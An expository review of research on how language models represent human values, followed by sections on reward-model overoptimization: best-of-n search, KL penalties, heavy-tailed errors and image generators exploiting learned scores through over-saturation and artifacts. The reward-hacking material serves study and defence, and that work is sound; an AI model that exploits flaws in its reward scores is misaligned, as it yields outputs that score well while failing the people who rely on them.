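The result is a direction, v, in the model's activation space. To score a new sentence, researchers multiply its activations by v entry by entry and add up the products. With v = (0.6, 0.8), a sentence with activations (2, 1) scores 2, and one with activations (1, −1) scores −0.2. To compare two values, they take the cosine similarity of their directions.

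This score has a good end and a bad end, unlike the similarities among photographs. The researchers decide which end is which when they sort the sentences, so the score doesn't show which end the model would prefer.

### The circle of human values

Many comparisons between language models and people rely on a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who identified ten basic values, including power, security, tradition, benevolence and self-direction. The theory arranges them in a circle, where neighbours such as tradition and conformity have compatible goals and values on opposite sides, such as security and self-direction, tend to conflict. The evidence comes from surveys, including a questionnaire in which people rate how much they resemble the individuals in 40 short descriptions. Researchers correlate the scores for each pair of values and draw a map that places strongly correlated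 values close together. The values on this map typically form a circle.

Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, drew such maps for seven language models. They told a model to imagine being a person who greatly values power, for example, and then gave it the questionnaire. They did this 100 times for each of the ten values. To compare a model's map with the human one, they used Procrustes analysis, which shifts, rotates and evenly scales one map to fit the other, much as Sanders and colleagues did with their maps of rocks. The score is

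similarity = 1 − d

where d is the squared distance that remains, as a share of the map's total squared spread. Yehudai and colleagues report it out of 100.

If people's ten values were evenly spaced around a circle, a map with two neighbouring values swapped would score 93, one with three separate pairs of neighbours swapped would score 78, and one with two opposite values swapped would score 36. The seven models scored between 71 and 88, so they got the broad arrangement right but could still have confused several neighbours. Larger models didn't consistently score higher.

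The score also depended on how the researchers mixed the ten prompts to imitate a population. According to earlier surveys, up to 53 per cent of people have no single dominant value. The mixture that scored best on average represented these people with answers the model gave without any value prompt.

The prompts alone don't explain the circle. If each prompt had raised only the value it named, every pair of values would have had the same slightly negative correlation, and their order on the map would have been arbitrary. The models must have adjusted the other nine values in roughly the way people do. But the study measures how well a model can play a person whose values it has learned about from text. Schwartz's theory was probably also in the models' training data, and the study doesn't show what their activations look like or how they behave without the instruction.

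### Opposite values with similar directions

In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for the ten values in the activations of Llama-2-7b-chat, a model from 2023. They had GPT-4o write passages that express a value and passages that don't, but the two sets also differed in topic. The passages about security often concerned money or online safety, while the contrasting ones covered other subjects. Of the 25 most frequent words in the security passages, 22 hardly appeared in the others. A direction based on these passages might have distinguished topics instead of values. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o reverse the value in each passage while keeping the setting, which reduced the number of frequent words largely confined to the security passages from 22 to 8.

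Jin and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of passage apart and used its weights as the direction for the value. Values that Schwartz puts in the same group tended to have similar directions, but so did some opposing values, including security and self-direction. They conclude that language models don't replicate the human value system.

A milder explanation is that the directions share a component unrelated to the particular value. For example, GPT-4o may have written about sensible, admirable people in the positive passages for both security and self-direction. Suppose the first number in each direction measures general approval, and the second runs from independence to safety. Security could then be (2, 1) and self-direction (2, −1). Their cosine similarity is 3/5, or 0.6, although their second numbers are opposites. Subtracting the shared (2, 0) from both would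 change the similarity to −1.

A similar problem arises with people, because some respondents agree with almost everything. Researchers usually correct for this by subtracting each person's average rating before comparing values. Jin and colleagues compared the directions without a similar correction, so their result may be weaker evidence of how the model relates security to self-direction than it seems.

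Some language models mix up moral goodness with grammatical correctness. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) used 17 sentences about actions ranging from donating a kidney to selling counterfeit cancer drugs, each in four versions with different numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost independent, with a correlation of 0.05. Three open models' moral ratings correlated with people's at 0.91 to 0.98, but the models also gave lower grammar ratings to sentences about bad acts. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B rated the grammar of an error-free sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.77, and that of a sentence about paying for clean water at 9.29.

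In another set of sentences, the same acts took place near an object with a known price, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist. The models rated how valuable the object was. The table compares their ratings with the actual price and with the morality of the act.

| Model | Correlation with price | Correlation with morality |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.60 | 0.46 |
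| Qwen3 235B | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.24 | 0.73 |

To find out whether the moral direction caused these errors, Cho and colleagues reversed it while the model was working. If v has length 1 and h is the model's activations, the change is

h′ = h − 2(v · h)v

Subtracting (v · h)v from h once removes the moral component, and subtracting it twice flips the component's sign. Flipping the sign made the models' ratings of grammar and price more accurate, so moral information had been interfering with both. Removing the component had no reliable effect even on moral ratings, perhaps because the models store moral information in several places.

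This makes it more plausible that Jin and colleagues' directions share a component. That component probably isn't just a pleasant or unpleasant tone, since Cho and colleagues found that tone didn't explain the link between morality and price. Their study also shows that a model's moral judgments can match people's almost perfectly even when morality affects other judgments that people keep separate from it.

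### Moral foundations

Another theory from psychology divides moral concerns into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) computed a direction for each foundation in 14 models, using about 200 short scenarios per foundation. Seven were base models, trained only to predict text, and the other seven were the same models after further training to follow instructions. For comparison, the researchers also used scenarios in which someone breaks a social convention without doing anything immoral.

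They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled with the foundations. A post about cruelty, for example, should score higher on the care direction than posts without that label. The researchers measured how far apart the scores were with

separation = W₁ / σ

W₁ is the average distance one set of scores would have to move to match the other, and σ is the scores' standard deviation. All five foundations were detectable in all seven base models, with separations from 0.16 to 0.71.

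Yu and colleagues describe the directions as highly separable, which is too strong for posts like these. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, a random labelled post would score higher than a random comparison post about 55 per cent of the time at a separation of 0.16 and 69 per cent at 0.71, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The reported separations are also somewhat too high because the researchers used the best layer for each foundation. The models distinguish the concerns that people distinguish, but the scores overlap heavily.

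None of these models had learned from pictures, so human-like vision isn't necessary for this kind of value representation. Further training changed the match differently in different models, increasing the separation for care by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B and reducing the separation for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B.

Adding a foundation's direction to a model's activations also changed its answers to a moral questionnaire, roughly in proportion to the amount added in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. Jin and colleagues similarly used their directions to make a model's advice favour a chosen value, even when the model was prompted to violate that value. But without a filter to limit the changes to questions about values, the model's average score on four unrelated knowledge tests fell from 47.6 to 27.2 per cent.

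### Predicting the side effects of training

By training models on one value at a time, Liu and colleagues tested whether the arrangement of a model's values matters for its behaviour, which comparing those values with a human survey doesn't show. They used two versions of the open model Olmo 3 and two of Qwen3, with two kinds of training. One used 4,000 pairs of responses per value and made the model more likely to give the response in each pair that better followed the value. The other trained the model to imitate responses that followed the value.

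Each combination of model and training method has a table of 49 trained values by 66 tested ones. The tests came from 11,188 scenarios, and another language model judged which value each answer favoured.

The researchers then tried to predict these tables from five kinds of representation, all computed before the training on single values:

- The text of each value's description, turned into a list of numbers by an embedding model.
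- The same embedding model applied to responses that follow or violate the value, with the averages subtracted.
- The tested model's own activations on such responses, again with the averages subtracted.
- The direction in which training on the value would push the activations.
- The difference in weights between a copy trained to follow the value and a copy trained to violate it.

Descriptions barely predicted the effects. The same embedding model did much better with examples of behaviour, so the descriptions seem to have been the main problem. For example, "support the user's autonomy" and "avoid being preachy" sound quite different but might call for many of the same responses. The methods based on activations did best.

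The best correlation obtained from activations, 0.45, explains about 20 per cent of the variation in ranks. The limit for any symmetrical measure, 0.89, would explain 79 per cent. Activations therefore help predict how the effects of training will spread, but they leave unexplained most of the variation that a similarity measure could predict.

The models' representations of which values are similar correlated closely across all eight combinations of model and training method, with correlations from 0.75 to 0.93. These correlations don't measure how closely the models match people, and they may come from the overlapping kinds of text the models learned from.

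Part of the study comes closer to comparing models with people. Liu and colleagues grouped 266 values by their activations in one model and checked whether values in the same group had similar training effects. They compared this grouping with one based on descriptions and with an existing list of 16 categories based on theories of human values, including Schwartz's. The activation-based groups scored 2.61 standard deviations above random groups of the same sizes, the theory-based categories 1.62 and the description-based groups 0.95. The theory-based categories partly predicted which values had similar training effects in these models, but less well than the activations did. A grouping based on people's similarity judgments might do better or worse than the theories.

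Developers train models on many values at once, so Liu and colleagues also looked at sets of values. They trained Qwen3-8B separately on 64 sets of six and measured each set's coherence:

coherence = average cosine similarity of the 15 pairs of values in the set

To test robustness, they inserted a response that violated the set into the conversation, as if the model had already given it, and sent a general follow-up message. They then checked how often a model that had originally followed its values returned to them. The coherence of a set correlated with robustness at 0.43. When coherence was computed from descriptions, the correlation was 0.12, which wasn't statistically significant.

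This result may partly reflect the amount of training on each theme, since six nearly identical values give the model six times as much training on one theme as six unrelated values do. The test also used inserted responses without searching for the most damaging ones, so it provides little evidence about how well the model would resist an optimizer. A coherent set of values also isn't necessarily a good one, since a model trained on six versions of obedience might stick to them very reliably.

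### A direction for expected success

In reinforcement learning, "value" instead means the reward a system can expect from its current position. A thief halfway through opening a safe is in a high-value position in this sense. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for this kind of value in Qwen3-8B in *The Value Axis*, which is easy to mistake for a study of human values.

The researchers used 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and is told only whether each attempt succeeded. In the next paragraph after the player worked out the rule, the researchers subtracted the average activations before the dash from the average activations after it. The resulting direction should represent the change from not having met the goal to having met it.

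The direction was also linked to the model's behavior outside the game. On competition mathematics problems, activations along it were higher when the model was confident in its answer and dropped just before it changed its approach. Increasing these activations made the model persist more and express less doubt. Decreasing them made it reconsider more often and write longer explanations of its code.

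Training on preferences shifted this internal estimate. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to pick one favoured word, such as "grapefruit", from lists. Before training, the favoured word had the highest value in 21 per cent of trials, about what chance would give. After training, this rose to 36 per cent. The trained models also wrote fewer code comments when told to use their favoured word in function and variable names, much as they did when the researchers directly raised their confidence.

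The model seems to have treated rewarded behaviour as a sign that things were going well, which is different from wanting the word. Raising the value of an option in the user's list didn't make the model choose it more often. The direction also doesn't measure whether the goal is good, so a model writing a convincing scam could score high because the scam was going well. Most of the evidence comes from one small model, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their direction may include quirks of the guessing game.

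### Declared and enacted values

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared the values that models declare with the ones they choose to follow. They collected 3,000 dilemmas from Reddit about work, money, education, relationships and ethics. For each dilemma, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 each wrote one possible action for each of Schwartz's ten values. The researchers arranged these actions into 15,000 four-option questions. In one dilemma, a separated parent objects to a child meeting the other parent's new partner, and the options include insisting on being consulted and focusing on the child's fun.

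Ten leading models from 2024 and 2025 answered these questions and the 40-item questionnaire. So did 55 people in the United States, of whom 47 passed enough attention checks to be included. Each person answered just over a hundred of the questions. The researchers measured a declared value by its questionnaire score and an enacted value by how often the model or person chose the matching action.

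| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Models' declared values and people's | 0.91 |
| Models' enacted values and people's | 0.99 |
| Models' declared and enacted values | 0.32 |
| People's declared and enacted values | 0.41 |

The models matched the average person very closely, but their questionnaire answers predicted their choices poorly. People's answers predicted their own choices about as poorly. A model that faithfully reproduced human values might therefore also reproduce the gap between people's principles and their choices.

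The size of the gap is uncertain. Each correlation compares lists of only ten numbers, one for each value, so anything below about 0.63 could easily be chance. The small difference between people and models is not meaningful. Part of the gap may also come from how the options were written. If the action written for power is usually unpleasant, hardly anyone will choose it, however much they value power in general. This could also explain why the ten models' choices had correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 with one another. Choosing from a list also differs from acting, because nobody in the study had to live with the consequences.

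Huang and colleagues also asked four models to pick the action that best reflected a given value, and the models chose correctly 88.7 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell when the researchers asked them to answer as someone who strongly holds that value. Gemini had the largest drop, averaging 3.9 percentage points. The researchers call this role-play resistance. But people who prize achievement don't always choose the most ambitious option, so some of the answers counted as errors could be realistic.

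The close match is also only with the average person, and individuals vary widely. The correlation between two people's choices ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared models with the full range of human judgments on 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. Models came close to people when nearly everyone agreed. When people were evenly divided, the share of GPT models' answers that called the behaviour acceptable differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points, often because the models kept giving the same verdict.

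The models' reasons were also less varied than people's. Russo and colleagues sorted the reasons into 60 values, and the ten most common made up 81.6 per cent of the models' mentions but 35.2 per cent of people's. Nine of the top ten were the same for both. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5 per cent of people's.

### Why a representation doesn't settle behaviour

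A value can influence a choice only if the computation that produces the choice uses it, gives it the right sign, and gives it enough weight against everything else. Suppose a model is selling a used car with a fault. Telling the buyer scores 2 for honesty and −1 for closing the sale, while hiding the fault scores −2 and 3. The model chooses the action with the higher total of

w × honesty + u × sale

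With w = 1 and u = 0.5, telling the buyer scores 1.5 and hiding the fault scores −0.5. With w = 0.2 and u = 1, telling the buyer scores −0.6 and hiding the fault scores 2.6. Two models with these weights would represent honesty in the same way and give the same answer when asked which action was more honest, but only the first would tell the buyer.

Real models don't have two separate weights like these, but how strongly a value influences a model's answers can still change separately from whether the model represents it. Yu and colleagues found moral directions in Mistral-7B both before and after instruction training, but a push of the same relative size along them shifted the model's questionnaire answers about 20 times as much after training. In the Qwen models, instruction training made such pushes two to four times less effective. As with Zhou's fear direction, these pushes show only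 that a direction can affect a model's answers.

### Whether different learners arrive at the same values

However, John Wentworth (2020) argues in *Alignment By Default* that models might come to share people's values without much special effort. He starts with the concept of a tree. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain everything there is to know about trees, but it would not mark where a tree begins or ends. Neural networks trained on pictures, by contrast, often represent trees with something simple, such as a single neuron or direction.

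Wentworth explains this by calling "tree" a natural abstraction, a summary of the information that matters at a distance. The presence of a tree makes a difference to someone across a field, but the exact position of a leaf cell doesn't. Any learner with limited memory would benefit from such summaries, so people and machines should tend to arrive at the same ones. Human values might be part of the summary of a human, much as a branching pattern is part of the summary of a tree.

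Wentworth gave a 70 per cent chance that systems trained to predict would develop a simple representation of human values. If such a system were then trained on human feedback, which is only a rough guide to what people value, it might use the representation it already has because that would be easiest. Wentworth put the chance of this second step at only 10 to 20 per cent, which makes the chance of both steps about 10 per cent. The feedback would have to be good enough to point to human values but too noisy for the system to learn the raters' quirks instead. Wentworth later narrowed the claim to the things that people's values are about and left open whether the values themselves are natural abstractions.

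Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when one mind's concepts must translate into another's. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, but may use different hidden concepts to do so. Alice's concept Λ is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's if it meets two conditions:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

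The first condition means that Λ accounts for everything the two sets of observations have in common. The second means that either set alone determines Λ, since H measures the remaining uncertainty. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium comes close to meeting both. A thermometer gives the same reading at either end of a room, and given the temperature, the molecules at one end provide no further information about those at the other. Both conditions are necessary for the guarantee, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his concept. The result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

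Honesty is much less like temperature. Someone may be scrupulous with clients and lie constantly at home, so their behavior in either setting isn't enough to work out how honest they are. The gap that Huang and colleagues found between questionnaire and dilemma scores suggests something similar about values. If a person's values met the second condition, either set of scores would be enough to work them out, and the two sets should agree closely. This is weak evidence, because the study used only ten values and imperfect options, but it suggests that "what a person values" may not be a single thing for different learners to find.

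The evidence of convergence is better for broad moral categories. Yu and colleagues found all five foundations in models that had only learned to predict text, and Liu and colleagues found similar relations among values in all four of their models. One would expect both results from Wentworth's argument, but also from training similar networks on similar text, much of it written by people who already use these categories. *Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the hypothesis, describing it as the claim that a wide variety of cognitive systems should converge on the same summaries. Since language models are not a wide variety of systems, a much better test would use systems that had learned about people without reading what they write.

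There is also direct evidence that models differ from people. For example, morality leaks into their price ratings, and the models in Russo and colleagues' study drew on a narrower range of reasons than people did. Even if a model's concept of a value fully matched the human one, the model might not act on it. Wentworth thought models were less likely to act on the shared concept than to form it.

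Approximate agreement between concepts also allows large errors on rare inputs. The entropy H in Wentworth and Lorell's mathematics weights inputs by how often they occur, so, like the noisy-channel argument, it gives almost no weight to the rare cases that an optimizer would look for. If Alice and Bob classified acts as honest or dishonest and disagreed about one act in a million, knowing Bob's classification would leave only about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

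## What happens when a learned preference score is optimized

If a model's ratings differ from people's on one act in a million, the difference does little harm while the model rates ordinary acts, but it can do a lot of harm once training rewards a generator for producing whatever the model rates highly.

### From votes to a score to a generator

Most reward models use σ to turn the difference between two scores into the probability of a choice, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Developers usually take a network that has already learned from text or pictures, make it output a single number r, and adjust it to reduce the average of

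loss = −log σ(r of the chosen output − r of the rejected output)

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.05 when the chosen output is 3 points ahead, and 3.05 when it is 3 points behind. In training, each vote changes the scores in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the rejected output. A pair that the model already gets right by 3 points therefore changes them about a tenth as much as a pair with equal scores. No vote directly trains the score of an output unlike any in the votes, so that score depends on how the network generalizes and on what it had learned before the votes.

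Developers then train a generator to score highly without straying too far from its original behaviour. They usually measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL = Σ p(y) × log(p(y) / p₀(y))

Here p₀(y) is the original probability of output y and p(y) is the new one. If the developers subtract β × KL from the average score, the best possible generator has

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

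where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Real training only approaches this ideal, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, approximate it by reweighting a large pool of finished outputs.

Suppose β is 1 and an output that originally appears once in 10,000 times scores 10 points more than all the others. Since exp(10) is about 22,000, the ideal generator produces that output 69 per cent of the time. The training has worked if the output is that good, but if the 10 points are a mistake, the generator now repeats the mistake in most of what it makes, despite the penalty.

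### A score that is almost always right

An artificial example shows that average agreement between a reward model's scores and true values can guarantee little. Suppose the true values of a generator's outputs follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores each output at its exact true value, except that it adds 10 points to one output in 10,000, picked at random.

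The correlation between score and true value is about 0.995. In a random pair of outputs, the better one has the higher score 99.99 per cent of the time. Even a test with 300,000 such pairs would include only about 60 overrated outputs, and the score would misrank roughly 30 of the pairs.

The simplest way to optimize a score, called best-of-n, is to generate n outputs and keep the one that scores highest. The table shows the average results.

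| Outputs searched | Score of the winner | True value of the winner | True value with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 7.9 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 4.9 |

In 99% of searches over 100 outputs, none of the outputs is overrated, so the highest-scoring one typically has a score and a true value near 2.5. A search over 100,000 outputs includes about ten overrated ones, and the best of those ten wins, with a score near 11.5 but a true value near 1.5. Someone who watched only the score would see steady progress. With a million outputs, the winner's true value only returns to about 2.5, the same as with 100.

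The correlation also doesn't limit how large the gap can become. If one output in 100 million scored 1,000 points too high, the correlation would still be 0.995, but a long enough search would find one of those outputs.

The result is very different when the errors are small and spread evenly. Suppose every score contains a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The correlation is again 0.995, but the best of 100,000 outputs now has both a score and a true value of about 4.4. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for independent errors of this kind. With both means at zero, it is

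expected true value = score × variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of error)

Even if the errors vary as much as the true values do, half of every gain in score is a gain in true value, so more search always helps.

### Light and heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out how much depends on the largest errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if

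e^(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ for every t > 0

so that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decline. A bell curve is light-tailed.

If the score is heavy-tailed, a generator can raise its average score to any level while keeping its KL arbitrarily close to zero. For example, if the chance of a score above x is 1/x², training could make scores above 1,000 appear once in 100 outputs instead of once in a million. That adds at least 10 points to the average, with a KL of about 0.08. Making scores above a million appear once in 100,000 outputs also adds at least 10 points, but with a KL of only about 0.00015. The generator has hardly changed, so the true value of its outputs need not have changed either. If the scores followed a bell curve, a KL of 0.00015 could raise the average by at most 0.017 standard deviations.

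Kwa and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, the true value of the best generator grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

Kwa and colleagues' tests of two open reward models were fairly reassuring. One of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. The researchers also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring string they found was so improbable that producing it one time in a hundred would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points.

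However, 16,000 texts would probably not include a flaw that affects one output in a million. Light tails also aren't enough to prevent a long decline. In the example with 10 extra points, the error can never exceed 10, so it isn't heavy-tailed. The true value eventually rises without limit, but it fell by about half between 1,000 and 100,000 outputs. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that real errors don't seem to be independent of quality. If brighter colours raise a picture's score while making it look worse, the error grows as the quality falls.

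### Measured rises and falls

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models. Collecting enough human judgments would have been very expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the gold score. They used 100,000 comparisons labelled by the larger model to train and check smaller reward models. They then optimized the smaller models' scores and recorded how the gold score changed.

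The gold score rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of KL, and a and b as numbers fitted to each reward model, the change in gold score was close to

- d(a − b × d) for best-of-n
- d(a − b × log d) for reinforcement learning

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using searches of up to 1,000 outputs, and it then correctly predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000. They point out that independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because the gold score would then keep rising with the optimized one. Either the errors have some other distribution, or something else is also going wrong.

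Larger reward models and more data both helped, although models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. At a given distance, it allowed a higher optimized score but didn't measurably improve the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty's effect may depend on their training settings.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

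Aouad and colleagues asked how much optimization a given number of votes can support. In their simplified model, the true values of outputs are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation s. With M comparisons, and with q as the share of outputs relevant to a given prompt, the average gain in true value is at most

s × √(2 × min{KL, log(1 + 2qM)})

The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs. The votes contain no information about any other outputs, so they can be used to identify, at most, the best relevant output among those 2M. Searching further increases KL without using any more information. If q is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises this limit by only about 37 per cent.

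To test this, the researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its choices. The highest gold score each one reached grew roughly with √log M, which explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variance. For the smallest models, log M fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns.

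A good representation should group outputs as people do, so that a vote about one output is also informative about similar ones. The assumption that true values are independent leaves this out. The models in the experiments could generalize in this way, and Aouad and colleagues tested them on new prompts, but the returns still diminished. Nobody varied how human-like the models were, so a better representation might still raise the whole curve.

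In these experiments, the gold scores come from another reward model instead of people. Any mistake that the two models share counts as agreement, so the measured gap may be smaller than the gap between the learned score and human judgment.

### Image generators and their scores

In image generation, preference scores are learned from people's votes, often starting from a vision model. HPSv2 and PickScore, for example, are both fine-tuned versions of CLIP. CLIP is a relatively good starting point by rating-based measures of human likeness. In Conwell and colleagues' study, its features predicted people's beauty ratings better than the features of any vision-only model did.

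This wasn't enough to make HPSv2 safe to optimize. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev to raise its HPSv2 score. The score kept rising, but around step 160 the pictures became severely over-saturated. When they instead used UnifiedReward, a score from a model that handles both pictures and text, the pictures more gradually became unnaturally dark.

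Other learned scores did little to help detect the problem. The generator trained on HPSv2 tended to over-saturate its pictures and got worse at following prompts, falling from 61.3 to 58.8 on a test graded by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet its PickScore rose from 22.42 to 22.62, and two other quality scores not used in training also rose.

Wang and colleagues blame part of the failure on how the training method uses scores. The method subtracts the group's average from each picture's score, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 0.301, 0.300 and 0.299 therefore become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, just as scores of 3, 2 and 1 would. When the pictures are nearly equal in quality, small score differences that may be noise therefore affect the generator's training as strongly as large ones would.

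The proposed remedy is to compare the pictures in pairs and reward each one for the share of comparisons it wins. Just converting UnifiedReward's scores into wins reduced the drift towards dark pictures and raised the prompt-following score slightly, from 63.6 to 64.3. Using a model built to compare two pictures directly raised the score to 69.5, so most of the measured improvement came from using a better model to judge the pictures.

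The conversion also doesn't stop small differences from being amplified, because a lead of 0.001 still counts as a full win. It may still help, because it limits how much the generator gains from finding one greatly overrated picture. In a group of eight, a single picture with an extreme score can get a normalized reward of up to 2.65, but a picture that wins every comparison gets only 1.53.

Hong and colleagues trained the same generator, Janus-Pro, with different rewards and compared the results. Training on HPS produced vivid, over-saturated pictures with objects in the wrong places. They also tried GDino, an object detector that checks whether the requested things are present, and ORM, a model that checks whether the picture matches the prompt. These rewards led to simple scenes with centred objects, and to less variety and realism. Combining HPS with GDino made training more stable,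 but the pictures were still too saturated.

Optimizing any of these rewards, including the combination, also produced structural errors such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, the researchers collected 202 pairs of generated pictures in which only one picture had visible errors. The table shows how often several scores favoured the one without errors.

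| Score | Favoured the clean picture | Tied | Favoured the flawed picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPS did about as well as chance, and Aesthetic Score and MANIQA tended to prefer the flawed picture. HPS does clearly better than chance on more ordinary pairs. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it predicted 72.9 per cent of people's choices in two preference data sets. The two studies may have used different versions of HPS, but the difference is what we would expect if a score is least reliable on the kinds of picture a model produces when trained to maximize that score.

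The last row is Hong and colleagues' own proposal. ArtifactReward asks a model that handles pictures and text whether a picture contains unrealistic errors, and uses

score = probability of "no" / (probability of "yes" + probability of "no")

The researchers used a program to repeatedly rewrite the question, without retraining the model, so that the answers would match the labels on about 200 pictures. They then added this score to the existing rewards. GPT-4o graded the results for the larger version of Janus-Pro as follows.

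| Reward used in training | Matches the prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS, GDino and ArtifactReward | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

The penalty made the pictures considerably more realistic but somewhat reduced their aesthetic quality. Part of that reduction may be an improvement, since the graders of aesthetic quality, like HPS, may reward strong colours. The evidence would be stronger if people had done the grading. ArtifactReward is also a learned score that got 39 of the 202 pairs wrong, and a generator trained on it for longer might learn to produce the errors it misses.

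Combining scores protects only against errors that at least one of them penalizes strongly enough. Wang and colleagues similarly found that adding CLIP's score to HPSv2 reduced the over-saturation without eliminating it. Ba and colleagues found that after 400 steps of training with CLIP's score alone as the reward, that score had risen by 7.3 per cent, while two scores trained on human preferences had fallen by 2.8 and 4.4 per cent.

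Ba and colleagues suggest that scores which predict human choices less well are easier to exploit. This is plausible when a score's errors are common, but the example with one overrated output in 10,000 shows that high accuracy doesn't guarantee that a score is hard to exploit. They also point out that the highest score a good picture can get depends on the prompt, so a single target for all prompts can push a generator past the scores good pictures can get on some of them. Their method instead takes its targets from the generator's own best pictures for each prompt. People preferred its results to those of other methods nearly 80 per cent of the time, but only 17.1 per cent of the pictures improved on all four scores.

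### Reading every possible answer

Researchers can score every possible one-word answer, whereas with pictures they can search only a tiny part of what a score might reward. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) did this for ten leading open reward models, scoring every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model works with, and each of these models has about 128,000 or 256,000 of them.

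Two models from the same developer gave quite different results. One gave its highest scores to "love" and words such as "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest mostly to words for violence, along with slurs. The other put "freedom" first and gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups, and "homosexuals" was among the second model's lowest-scoring answers. The researchers suspect that these group names appear mostly in rejected answers in the training data, so the models learned to penalize the words themselves.

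The researchers used a gradient-guided search for longer answers, which are too numerous to check one by one. For the first of the two models, "LOVE" was the highest-scoring single token, at 4.56. It scored 9.05 with two asterisks on each side, a common way of marking bold text. An optimizer would learn to add the asterisks even though they hardly improve the answer.

To compare the models with people, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between more than 7,000 things, people and ideas. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ:

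τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The average τ between a model's ranking and the human ranking was 0.29, meaning the two rankings put about 65 per cent of pairs in the same order. Between two models it was 0.55, or about 78 per cent. The models therefore seem to share preferences that they didn't get from these users. Averaging several models wouldn't remove those shared preferences, which would also be a problem for ensembles of text rewards.

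The models ranked some items very differently from people. People ranked "Universe" first and "Breathing" around 16th, but the models' average rank for each was about 320th. "Black people" was around 203rd for people and 6,591st for the models. The models agreed with people less on the bottom hundred items (τ = 0.08) than on the top hundred (τ = 0.19). People ranked the Holocaust last, but most of the models ranked it substantially higher.

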